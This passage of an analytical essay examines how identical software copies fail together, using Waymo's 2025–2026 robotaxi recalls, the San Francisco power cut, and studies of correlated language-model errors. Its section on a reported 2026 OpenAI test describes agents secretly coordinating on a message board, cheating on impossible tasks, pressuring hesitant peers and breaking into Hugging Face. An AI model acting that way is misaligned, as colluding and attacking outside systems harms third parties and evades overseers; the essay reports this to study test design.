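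Waymo tests new software in simulation, on closed tracks, and on public roads with a specialist behind the wheel. In its published safety case, Waymo aims to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, which is a weaker claim than saying the cars will never make a dangerous mistake.

The company also widens use gradually. Its cars first drove on freeways only with a safety driver aboard. Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* reports that in 2024 they began carrying employees on Phoenix freeways without one, and later carried paying customers. The company added California freeways in November 2025. When something goes wrong in use, a Field Safety Committee can restrict where the cars drive or order an urgent software change, and a Safety Board decides whether to recall them.

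### Crashes per mile

Waymo publishes comparisons between its crash rate and an estimate for human drivers in similar conditions. In December 2025, it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 80% fewer with any injury, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. Its figure for serious injuries rose to 92% by June 2026 and 95% by November, when its figure for any injury was 82%. The fleet also grew quickly. A 2024 recall covered all 672 of Waymo's cars, and the November 2026 recalls covered 4,488.

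Waymo's data reached 170 million driverless miles in May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (2026). Waymo said its cars were 13 times safer than human drivers in crashes involving pedestrians, which means about 92% fewer such crashes.

The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles were falling, based on the newspaper's own analysis of federal data. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025, but the company had also put many more cars on the road. The average crash rate therefore seems to have held steady as the fleet grew, and may have improved.

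Two reasons for caution about the size of the advantage are that Waymo chose the human benchmark and that people often don't report minor crashes to the police. A comparison that includes minor crashes therefore depends on a correction for the unreported ones. This is less of a problem for serious injuries, which are less likely to go unreported.

If the published percentages are running totals, they also respond slowly to change. Doubling the crash rate over the latest tenth of the cars' miles would raise the overall rate by only a tenth. The improvement from 91% to 95% is large for a running total, since it means that serious crashes fell from 9% of the human rate to 5%. If the benchmark didn't change, Waymo's mileage would have had to grow to about 1.8 times its earlier total, even with no serious crashes in the added miles. That is possible for a fast-growing fleet, but a revised benchmark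 could also explain part of the improvement.

Robotaxis have not yet driven enough miles to judge their death rate reliably. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 16% chance of driving 170 million miles without a death.

Raw crash counts are even harder to interpret. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars were in 536 of the 572 crashes involving autonomous vehicles that California had recorded for 2026 by 19 November. Without each company's mileage, this count mostly shows which company has the most cars on the road.

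All these figures also leave out failures that don't end in a crash. Most of the incidents behind Waymo's recent recalls didn't involve a crash, so they barely affect its crash rate.

### Five recalls in twelve months

The table lists Waymo's recalls from December 2025 to November 2026. The first three rows come from the company's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The last two rows, for recalls 26E086 and 26E087, rely on press accounts, The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

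| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Incidents | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed for a school bus, then drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out | 12 citations, no collisions | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for deep water on a faster road | One, with an empty car | Limits based on weather and maps from 20 April, with a final fix still in development in May |
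| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones at speed | 13 | Software update, 16–29 June, and better warning of planned closures |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept going | 11, no collisions | No freeway trips while Waymo works on a fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove off after losing sight of an officer directing traffic | One collision | Software update, mid-September to 6 November |

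In each of the first three filings, Waymo put the share of vehicles with the defect at 100%. It had done the same in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which covered a recall of 1,212 cars that sometimes hit chains and gates. Waymo can list every car with a software defect because it owns all its cars and knows which software each one runs, whereas a company with a batch of badly soldered cameras would have to estimate how many were faulty.

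This strongly supports the idea that testing one copy tests them all, at least for software defects. But the share of cars with a defect doesn't measure how often the defect causes a failure. All 3,067 cars had the school-bus defect for about two months, and Waymo linked 12 citations to it. Even if each citation went to a different car, only 0.4% of the fleet was cited. The other cars either never met the conditions that triggered the defect or did so without getting a ticket.

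### The school-bus update and its repair

Waymo's cars had a feature meant to stop them holding up buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting other road users' movements. The combination could cause a car waiting for a stopped school bus to classify itself as in the way. The car would then drive on to clear the path while children might still be getting off.

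The older feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release. The miles driven on earlier versions therefore said nothing about it.

The new software reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up what the company later identified as the first event. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause, and on 30 October the Field Safety Committee ordered an urgent update. Waymo validated the update and installed it on every car by 17 November. The company's monitoring therefore worked fairly well, although the whole fleet had the defect for about two months.

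The update did not end the violations. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19, at least five of which happened after Waymo had told the district about a software fix. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, since the rollout took 12 days.

NHTSA avoided that ambiguity by counting from 17 November, when every car had the new software. On 6 November 2026, it opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the remedy date, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo told Reuters that it had greatly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

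Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it reduced their rate. The defect was widespread for about two months before the repair on 17 November, and the period in which Waymo acknowledges citations ended about four months after it. If the rate had stayed constant over those six months, two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the repair. If the repair had halved the rate, the split would have been even. To measure the repair's effect, NHTSA would need to compare the number of incidents per school bus encountered before and after it.

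The later incidents may also have had other causes. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and then moved off after a remote worker wrongly confirmed that no children were present, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises Safety Concerns*. Correcting how the car reasoned about priority vehicles would not have prevented this incident. A test of the car alone might have missed the problem, because the remote staff are part of the service.

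### Closed lanes, twice

Waymo's freeway problems began in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved its information about closures and its response to them.

On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. In some cases the software had not recognised the construction zone, and in others it had prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway. One passenger, Elliot Slade, told CBS News he thought he and his fiancée were going to die.

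Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May. This time it changed the software to make the cars recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when they might be inside one. It also gave remote staff more ability to help. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June and was due back in the Bay Area around the end of July (Barmann, 2026, *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*).

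The closed-lane incidents that AutoSpies lists from the later recall begin on 1 October, about three months after freeway driving resumed. If there were no such incidents in those months, that was weaker evidence than it seemed that none would follow. By the formula for an observer with no prior opinion, 98 days without an incident give about a 71% chance of another 40 days without one if the fleet stays the same size, and a lower chance if it grows.

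Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) objected to two events in particular. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo reported three more closed-lane incidents on 9 November.

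On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the agency called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the agency stressed that the November events followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions. Waymo then stopped offering freeway rides in its other markets too. It pointed out that the Route 101 events involved no injuries or collisions, and called them "largely isolated incidents".

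The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar hazards. It was still in force in late November, after the company filed its latest recalls, according to SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*.

It is hard to tell how much the June update helped. Waymo listed 13 incidents over the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 over the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The counts are similar, but the fleet was larger in the autumn, and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. Comparing the rates would require the number of freeway closures the cars approached in each period.

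Waymo's response to floods also seems to have been incomplete at first. On 20 April, an empty car in San Antonio, Texas, reached deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and slowed down, but still drove in and was swept away. The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from driving where and when faster roads were at high risk of flooding. But in May, it paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. NHTSA told the company to file an amended report once it could describe a final remedy.

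These repairs are better evidence about testing than the original defects. Before the first incident, Waymo might not have thought of a particular arrangement of cones. By June, it knew what had gone wrong and had designed an update to prevent it, but cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Passing tests built from known failures was evidently not enough, either because the new closures differed from the old ones or because the tests reproduced the old ones poorly.

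### How long a test fleet would have waited

The incident counts give a rough estimate of how long 20 test cars would have had to drive before meeting one of these triggers by chance. The estimate assumes that the test cars drive the same mix of roads as the fleet, that the incident rate is constant, and that every incident was recorded. In the school bus case, 3,067 cars drove for 60 days, or about 184,000 car-days, with 12 citations. That is one citation per 15,300 car-days, or one every 767 days for 20 cars.

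The construction-zone estimate counts the three days with incidents rather than the 13 cars, because seven cars that enter the same kind of closure on one day are not independent trials, and a test fleet would encounter the closure only if it happened to be there. The flood estimate uses one event in 170 million miles and assumes each car drives 150 miles a day.

| Trigger | Average wait for 20 test cars | Time needed for a 95% chance of meeting it |
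|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2 years | 6 years |
| Freeway construction zone | 7 years | 20 years |
| Flooded road | 155 years | 465 years |

The true waits were probably shorter, because a citation requires a witness or a camera and many violations may have had neither. If the cars illegally passed school buses ten times as often as they were cited, the average wait falls from two years to 11 weeks. That is still too long for a company that updates its software every few weeks. The August release was broadly deployed about 26 days later, in mid-September. In that time, 20 cars together would have had about a 3% chance of an incident at the cited rate, and 29% at ten times that rate.

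A scenario test could have found the fault much faster. If the defective software drove on past one in 100 stopped school buses, about 300 simulated stops would give a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. But each simulated bus would need traffic around it and would have to stay stopped long enough for the software to treat it as an obstruction. A simulation in which every bus moves off after ten seconds might never trigger the fault.

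The flood defect looks the easiest to find. Waymo said its cars may slow but not stop when they detect water that could be too deep. If the cars usually behaved like that, a few runs at a flooded stretch of test track would have shown it. Finding the officer defect requires a more specific scene. AutoSpies reported that the car obeyed an officer's signal to stop, then moved into the path of another vehicle after passing traffic hid the officer. The car would have passed a test in which the officer stayed in plain view.

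School buses, roadworks, floods and police officers are on any sensible list of things a taxi will meet, but they can combine with other traffic in endless ways, so the right test is easier to design after a failure than before it. Developers can partly address this by running every new version through the same large set of scenes as the old one and examining any difference in behaviour. This would have suited the school-bus fault, which first appeared with the August release. It would have been less useful for floods and construction zones, because those recalls cover software going back to March 2022, and the comparison would show no difference if both versions drove into the water.

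### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a much worse single incident in 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had hit them. California suspended Cruise's licence to operate, and the company eventually paused all its robotaxis, according to Engadget's *Waymo issues recall after one its self-driving taxis crashed into a pole*.

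California's regulators treated Waymo more leniently than Cruise. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times without a reported collision. The company lost access to the state's freeways but kept its service on city streets, while Cruise lost its driverless service.

The fault in the Cruise case would also have been harder to find before release. Tests of collision avoidance normally end with a collision or a near miss, so even thousands of them would not have revealed it. To find it, a tester would have had to let another vehicle knock a dummy into the taxi's path, then keep the test running after the impact to see what the taxi did next.

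Tesla's newer robotaxi service has too short a record to compare its rates usefully with Waymo's. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after the vehicle launched in Austin. The investigation shows that regulators are watching closely, but it provides little evidence of how the cars compare with Waymo's over millions of miles.

### What the public record leaves out

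Federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles, and these reports can quickly lead to investigations. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists a crash report as the reason the agency opened an investigation that month. But there may be no crash report when a car passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anything, or stalls in a power cut. NHTSA opened its original school-bus investigation after a media report of one incident.

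Recalls include defects that have not caused a crash, but the company has some control over when those defects become public. The law requires a manufacturer to report a defect once it decides in good faith that the defect is related to safety (NBC Washington, *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes months after fixing problem*). Waymo finished the school-bus update more than three weeks before it filed the recall. The collision at the police-controlled junction happened on 8 May 2026, and the recall came 195 days later, after the repair was complete.

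In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman asks why Waymo did not treat its early fixes as recalls from the start, and whether it reported them to NHTSA at the time. Waymo says it told state and federal regulators about its freeway restrictions in May, before filing the June recall. That partly answers the question about reporting to regulators, but researchers and the public had to wait for the filing.

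Some information stays private even after that. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that NHTSA's summary of the school-bus query marks the total number of incidents as confidential. A crash report published by NHTSA (2026) appears to describe the collision at the police-controlled junction. It places the crash in Austin and gives the car's speed as 8 mph, but the day and street names are blacked out, so outsiders can't easily match crash reports to recalls.

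The most important gap is that Waymo's recall reports list incidents but not how many school buses, closures or floods the cars handled correctly. Waymo probably has the data to count these encounters, since its monitoring found the first school-bus event without a citation. If it published the counts for each software version, anyone could check whether a repair had worked. Suppose the cars wrongly passed one stopped bus in 100 before the update. Over the next 3,000 encounters, they would wrongly pass about 30 if the update had no effect and about three if it cut the rate tenfold.

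To judge the tests as well as the cars, outsiders would also need Waymo's test results from before each release. The filing on the school-bus update mentions "successful validation" but doesn't give the number of simulated or staged buses, or how often the cars failed. If the new software had passed 10,000 simulated buses without an error and then failed at one real bus in 500, the simulated buses must have differed from real ones in a way that affected the software's behaviour. If Waymo had tried only 50, the test would have been too small to reliably reveal a failure that rare.

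## Do copies with the same weights fail together?

All 3,871 cars in Waymo's June 2026 recall had the construction-zone defect, but no more than seven drove into a closed zone on any one day. A fire service needs to know whether hundreds of cars could ever do so on the same day, and it can't learn that from the average failure rate.

The worry is a common-cause failure, like the one that shut all the hotel's locks on 29 February. Such failures are especially dangerous because they also disable the backups. If three pumps draw power from one cable, they all stop when it breaks, and a fourth on the same cable would stop too.

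### What a small correlation does

Suppose N copies each have a probability p of failing on a given day. The correlation ρ between any two copies is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. Each copy contributes a variance of p(1−p), and each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of ρp(1−p), so the variance of the day's total is:

Np(1−p)[1 + (N−1)ρ]

In a fleet of 4,000 taxis, each with a probability p = 0.001 of failing on a given day, four fail on an average day. If they fail independently, the standard deviation of the daily count is 2, and more than ten fail on about one day a year. If the correlation ρ between any two taxis' failures is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 13.

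Even with a correlation of only 0.01, when one taxi fails, the chance that any other given taxi fails that day rises from 0.1% to 1.1%. Across the fleet, that means an average of about 44 other failures instead of four.

The formula gives the spread of the daily totals but not their pattern. A correlation of 0.01 could mean about 44 failures on one day in 11 and none on the other ten. It could also mean nearly four failures on an ordinary day and the entire fleet failing once in 100,000 days, or about 274 years. A company could hire enough tow trucks for 44 failures in a day but probably not for the whole fleet.

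Dividing N by the term in square brackets gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent copies that would estimate the average failure rate equally well:

N / [1 + (N−1)ρ]

When ρ is 0.01, a day's record from 4,000 taxis gives as much information as one from about 98 independent taxis, and a larger fleet could never raise that number above 100. A record from 20 test taxis still gives as much information as one from about 17 independent taxis. A correlation that largely determines how bad the fleet's bad days are therefore has little effect on a small test.

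The test can't measure the correlation either, because over 30 days the company should expect only 0.06 pairs of its 20 taxis to fail on the same day. The full fleet would average about 88 such pairs a day, compared with eight if failures were independent.

### A trigger that strikes every copy

Now suppose that a trigger makes all the taxis fail together on one day in 1,000. The average is still four failures a day, but a 30-day test of 20 taxis has a 97% chance of recording no failures. If the taxis failed independently at the same rate, that chance would be 55%.

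If a trigger makes either all 20 taxis fail on a given day or none of them, the test's 600 taxi-days count as only 30 independent observations. By the zero-failure bound, 600 independent observations without a failure would support an upper limit of one failure per 200 taxi-days. With 30, the company can rule out only triggers that occur more often than about one day in ten.

A test would have to last about eight years to have a 95% chance of including a day when the taxis fail together, whether it used 20 taxis or 2,000. If the taxis failed independently, a test of 20 would have the same chance of including a failure in only about five months.

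A tester who can guess the trigger doesn't have to wait for it, since setting a lock's clock to 29 February takes a minute.

### Why shared weights are not enough

Copies with the same weights have the same chance of failing in the same context. Call this chance r(c) for context c. If the copies don't affect one another or rely on a common service, each one's outcome is a separate random draw once its context is fixed. Any correlation between two copies must then come from the contexts they meet:

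ρ = Cov[r(C₁), r(C₂)] / [p(1−p)]

Here C₁ and C₂ are the contexts that the two copies meet on the same day. If the contexts are independent, the covariance is zero, no matter how serious the shared defect is. Suppose 4,000 taxis have the tram defect, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of meeting a tram with open doors on any given day. An average of four fail per day, with a standard deviation of 2, just as if their faults were unrelated. But if a power cut strands every tram in the city with its doors open, hundreds of taxis could fail within an hour.

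Copies given the same context may not fail together either. If 1,000 people send a chatbot the same prompt, and it answers that prompt wrongly 3% of the time, about 30 will get a wrong answer. The copies fail together only if the prompt nearly always produces the error.

But a shared defect can make a forecast wrong for the whole fleet even when failures are spread evenly over time. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that its software has a defect causing 40 failures a day, and expects no failures otherwise. The expected number is four a day, but the fleet will have either about 40 every day or none.

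Copies can therefore fail together because many receive the same input, depend on the same service, or influence one another. The evidence for each cause comes from quite different sources.

### Mistakes that language models share

Most research on shared mistakes compares different models rather than copies of one. The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined more than 350 language models. It used two public collections of multiple-choice answers, one from 349 models and the other from 71, and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

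In the larger of the two collections, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other collection, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random. Models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for shared companies and architectures. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

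Random choice is a weak baseline, because exam questions often include a tempting wrong option that people choose too. The figures also don't include how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. Still, they suggest that a company can't assume models from two suppliers will make independent mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked people independently at random and 75% if they had all used the same ranking.

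In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, yet a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The comparison with the best model is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until the answers are marked.

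*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the effective-sample-size formula, the three forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but these figures come from other research, which may have used easier or harder questions.

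Repeated runs of a single model are closer to identical copies. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, ten judgements of the same item gave about as much information as 1.4 independent ones, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.7. If two copies each erred once in 1,000 times and their errors were equally correlated, they would be wrong together about 700 times in a million, compared with once in a million if they erred independently. The second copy would therefore catch only about 30% of the first one's errors.

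The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that people may mistake this kind of agreement for confirmation. The same problem affects automated grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading another's, mistakes that the two models shared counted as correct. A developer who grades a test with a model closely related to the one being tested could miss the failures that both models share.

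In all these studies, the models answer identical questions, which is the condition most likely to make them fail in the same way. The studies don't measure how often a fleet's users ask the same question on the same day.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went out across the city. Jacobs reports in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* that Waymo had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area. Many of them stopped at junctions or in traffic lanes, and the company suspended its service.

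Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says the cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm a decision. With so many signals out, these requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars, and the rule had worked in smaller outages.

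This is a failure of a shared service, and it depends on scale. In a made-up example, a company has 3,000 taxis and 60 remote staff, who can each answer one request a minute. On a normal day, each taxi asks for help every five hours, so staff receive ten requests a minute and answer them at once. In a blackout, each moving taxi asks every 30 minutes. Requests start at 100 a minute, but staff can answer only 60, so the queue grows until about 1,200 taxis are stationary, each waiting about 20 minutes.

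In the same blackout and with the same software, 20 test taxis sharing one remote operator would have one or two stopped at a time, typically for a couple of minutes. The fleet has one operator for every 50 taxis. A tester could imitate the fleet by letting the operator answer only two requests every five minutes, but would have to think of the help desk as part of the system under test.

Some robotaxis in San Francisco also blocked others, so staff might have needed to free them in a particular order, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. It suggested that this would be hard for a company that manages each car separately. The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A car that loses its connection can't get remote help even if staff are free.

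During a December power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's robotaxis stopped for at least two minutes nearly 1,600 times, according to company data reported in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* (Wang, 2026). A hearing summary from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, gives the figure as over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this probably also counts stoppages, since Waymo had only about half as many cars in the area. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one of them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

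The power cut is good evidence that a fleet can fail together in a way that a few cars would not, but weak evidence that running the same neural network was the cause. The cars also shared a confirmation rule and a help desk, and they all faced the same blackout. A fleet running ten different networks might have stalled just as badly if every car had called the same help desk.

Waymo's cars have since run into trouble together at least twice more. In July 2026, several ran out of battery while stuck in holiday traffic in San Francisco (Trock, 2026, *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*). In November, the company paused service in the city after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). In both cases, many cars seem to have met the same conditions.

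### Agents that recruited one another

Copies can influence one another during a test, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI was running cybersecurity exercises on agents that were supposed to work alone. Some agents found a way to exchange messages on an improvised message board, and a group of them later broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outside investigators examine the records, and their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

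About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased research model, and nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. But copies with the same weights didn't all join. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents across several models. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack.

Whether an agent took part depended largely on its task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the exercise's 898 tasks. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents kept searching when their task was impossible but had little reason to look for help when they could solve it. According to a technical report by OpenAI, agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to find and use the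 board.

Up to this point, the incident fits the formula for shared contexts, since copies with the same weights faced similar impossible tasks and reacted similarly. On the board, however, agents also responded to each other. On 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another confirmed it. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR found that they joined partly because they expected the work to help everyone's cheating, and partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

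One agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm an outside company's systems, but continued when another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Others refused throughout, and OpenAI quotes several that called the activity unethical and left.

Sharing weights may have made cooperation easier. METR noticed that agents often understood very terse messages at once, and suggests this may be because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This is a guess, and identical weights weren't necessary for cooperation, since GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined.

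### What single-agent tests could have shown

Tests of single agents could have revealed part of this, because an agent working alone on an impossible task can still probe its surroundings or try to cheat. OpenAI found afterwards that both behaviours had become more common during training. In late May, one of its teams had also seen an agent using an earlier message board.

But no test of a lone agent could show how the group would behave. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which an agent tested alone has no chance to do. A lone agent also receives no assignments, deadlines or pressure from other agents, so a tester can't tell whether it would give in to them.

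A tester could measure part of the effect with one copy by planting messages that seem to come from other agents and counting how often the copy goes along with them. Each test would take few resources, so the tester could run thousands. But the tester would have to write the messages, and might not think of the ones real agents would send after working together for several days.

Even a group test can miss misbehaviour that spreads between agents if the group is too small. Suppose, for illustration, that each agent that starts misbehaving has a one-in-500 chance of persuading any other agent that reads its messages to do the same. In a group of 20, it recruits 0.04 others on average, and the misbehaviour dies out almost immediately. In a group of 1,200 of the same agents, it recruits about 2.4, each of which may recruit more, so the misbehaviour will probably spread to most of the group.

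For its investigation, METR had to rely heavily on AI agents to read over 1,000 very long transcripts, and it warns that these agents made mistakes. The rise from 20% to over 90% also covers only agents that were already breaking the rules by communicating on the board.

The incident is not a forecast for released products, because OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its customers' versions have. In a later evaluation, adding the standard instructions and software from its products could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. If persuasiveness fell that much in the illustration above, the spread would stop even among 1,200 agents. But the evaluation measured attacks rather than persuasiveness, so the comparison is only suggestive.

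### One defect and one repair

Identical copies also have a large advantage, because a company that finds a defect in one copy can correct it in all of them. After the power cut, Waymo said it was sending every car an update with more information about regional outages, so that the cars would more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights are out. Retraining 4,000 human drivers would take much longer. OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, so nobody can start more copies of it.

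A mixed fleet can even have more failures in total than a uniform one. Suppose 4,000 taxis share a defect that causes four independent failures a day, and the company needs five days after the first failure to repair it. The company should expect about 21 failures. If the fleet were instead split equally among ten versions, each with its own defect that was just as frequent per taxi, the company would have to discover each defect separately. It should expect three failures from each version, or 30 in all.

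The comparison changes if a defect disables every affected copy at once. The single-version fleet loses all 4,000 taxis before anyone can begin a repair, while the mixed fleet loses 400 at a time, on ten separate occasions. The total is the same, but a city can probably cope with 400 stalled taxis more easily than with 4,000. Whether a company should use one version or several therefore depends largely on how often copies fail at the same time. Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that different versions would share some defects, so the mixed fleet would do less well than this example implies.

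An update sent to every copy can make them fail together if it is faulty, as Waymo's school-bus update was. Releasing repairs in stages reduces this risk but leaves some copies with the old defect for longer.

### Measuring how often copies fail together

Bengio and colleagues described the evidence on correlated failures among deployed agents as limited, and the Hugging Face incident adds only one case, from inside a developer's test system. The measurement itself is simple for a company with good records. If V is the variance of the fleet's daily failure count, then:

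ρ = {V / [Np(1−p)] − 1} / (N−1)

If a fleet of 4,000 taxis averages four failures a day with a variance of 164, the correlation between failures of different taxis on the same day is about 0.01. To estimate this from daily counts, the company would need to keep the software and fleet size fairly constant, or adjust for changes in them.

Outsiders rarely have such records. In January 2026, Waymo still wouldn't tell California's regulator how many cars had stalled in the power cut, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). City officials had the stoppage data by March, but SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, said the city's own records could not fully show how the cars had affected emergency response.

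A company also couldn't tell from a single value of ρ whether shared weights made cars fail together. To find out, it could run two independently trained versions in the same city and assign them to cars at random. Cars on both versions would meet the same weather, roadworks and power cuts, and call the same help desk. If two cars on the same version fail together more often than two cars on different versions, the excess comes from something that copies of the same version share. If there is no excess, running several versions offers little protection against simultaneous failures.

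To test agents, a developer could give the same tasks to copies that work alone, copies that see planted messages, and groups of various sizes whose members can communicate with each other. Comparing the results would separate the effect of task difficulty from the effect of other agents. The developer couldn't use the model behind the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has withdrawn it even from its own researchers.

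A company would learn little about the rarest triggers from either method. A trigger that occurs on one day in 1,000 has only a 31% chance of appearing in a year of complete records. To study such triggers, the company would have to stage them, for example by simulating a citywide blackout with every car in the fleet asking for help and the usual number of staff answering.
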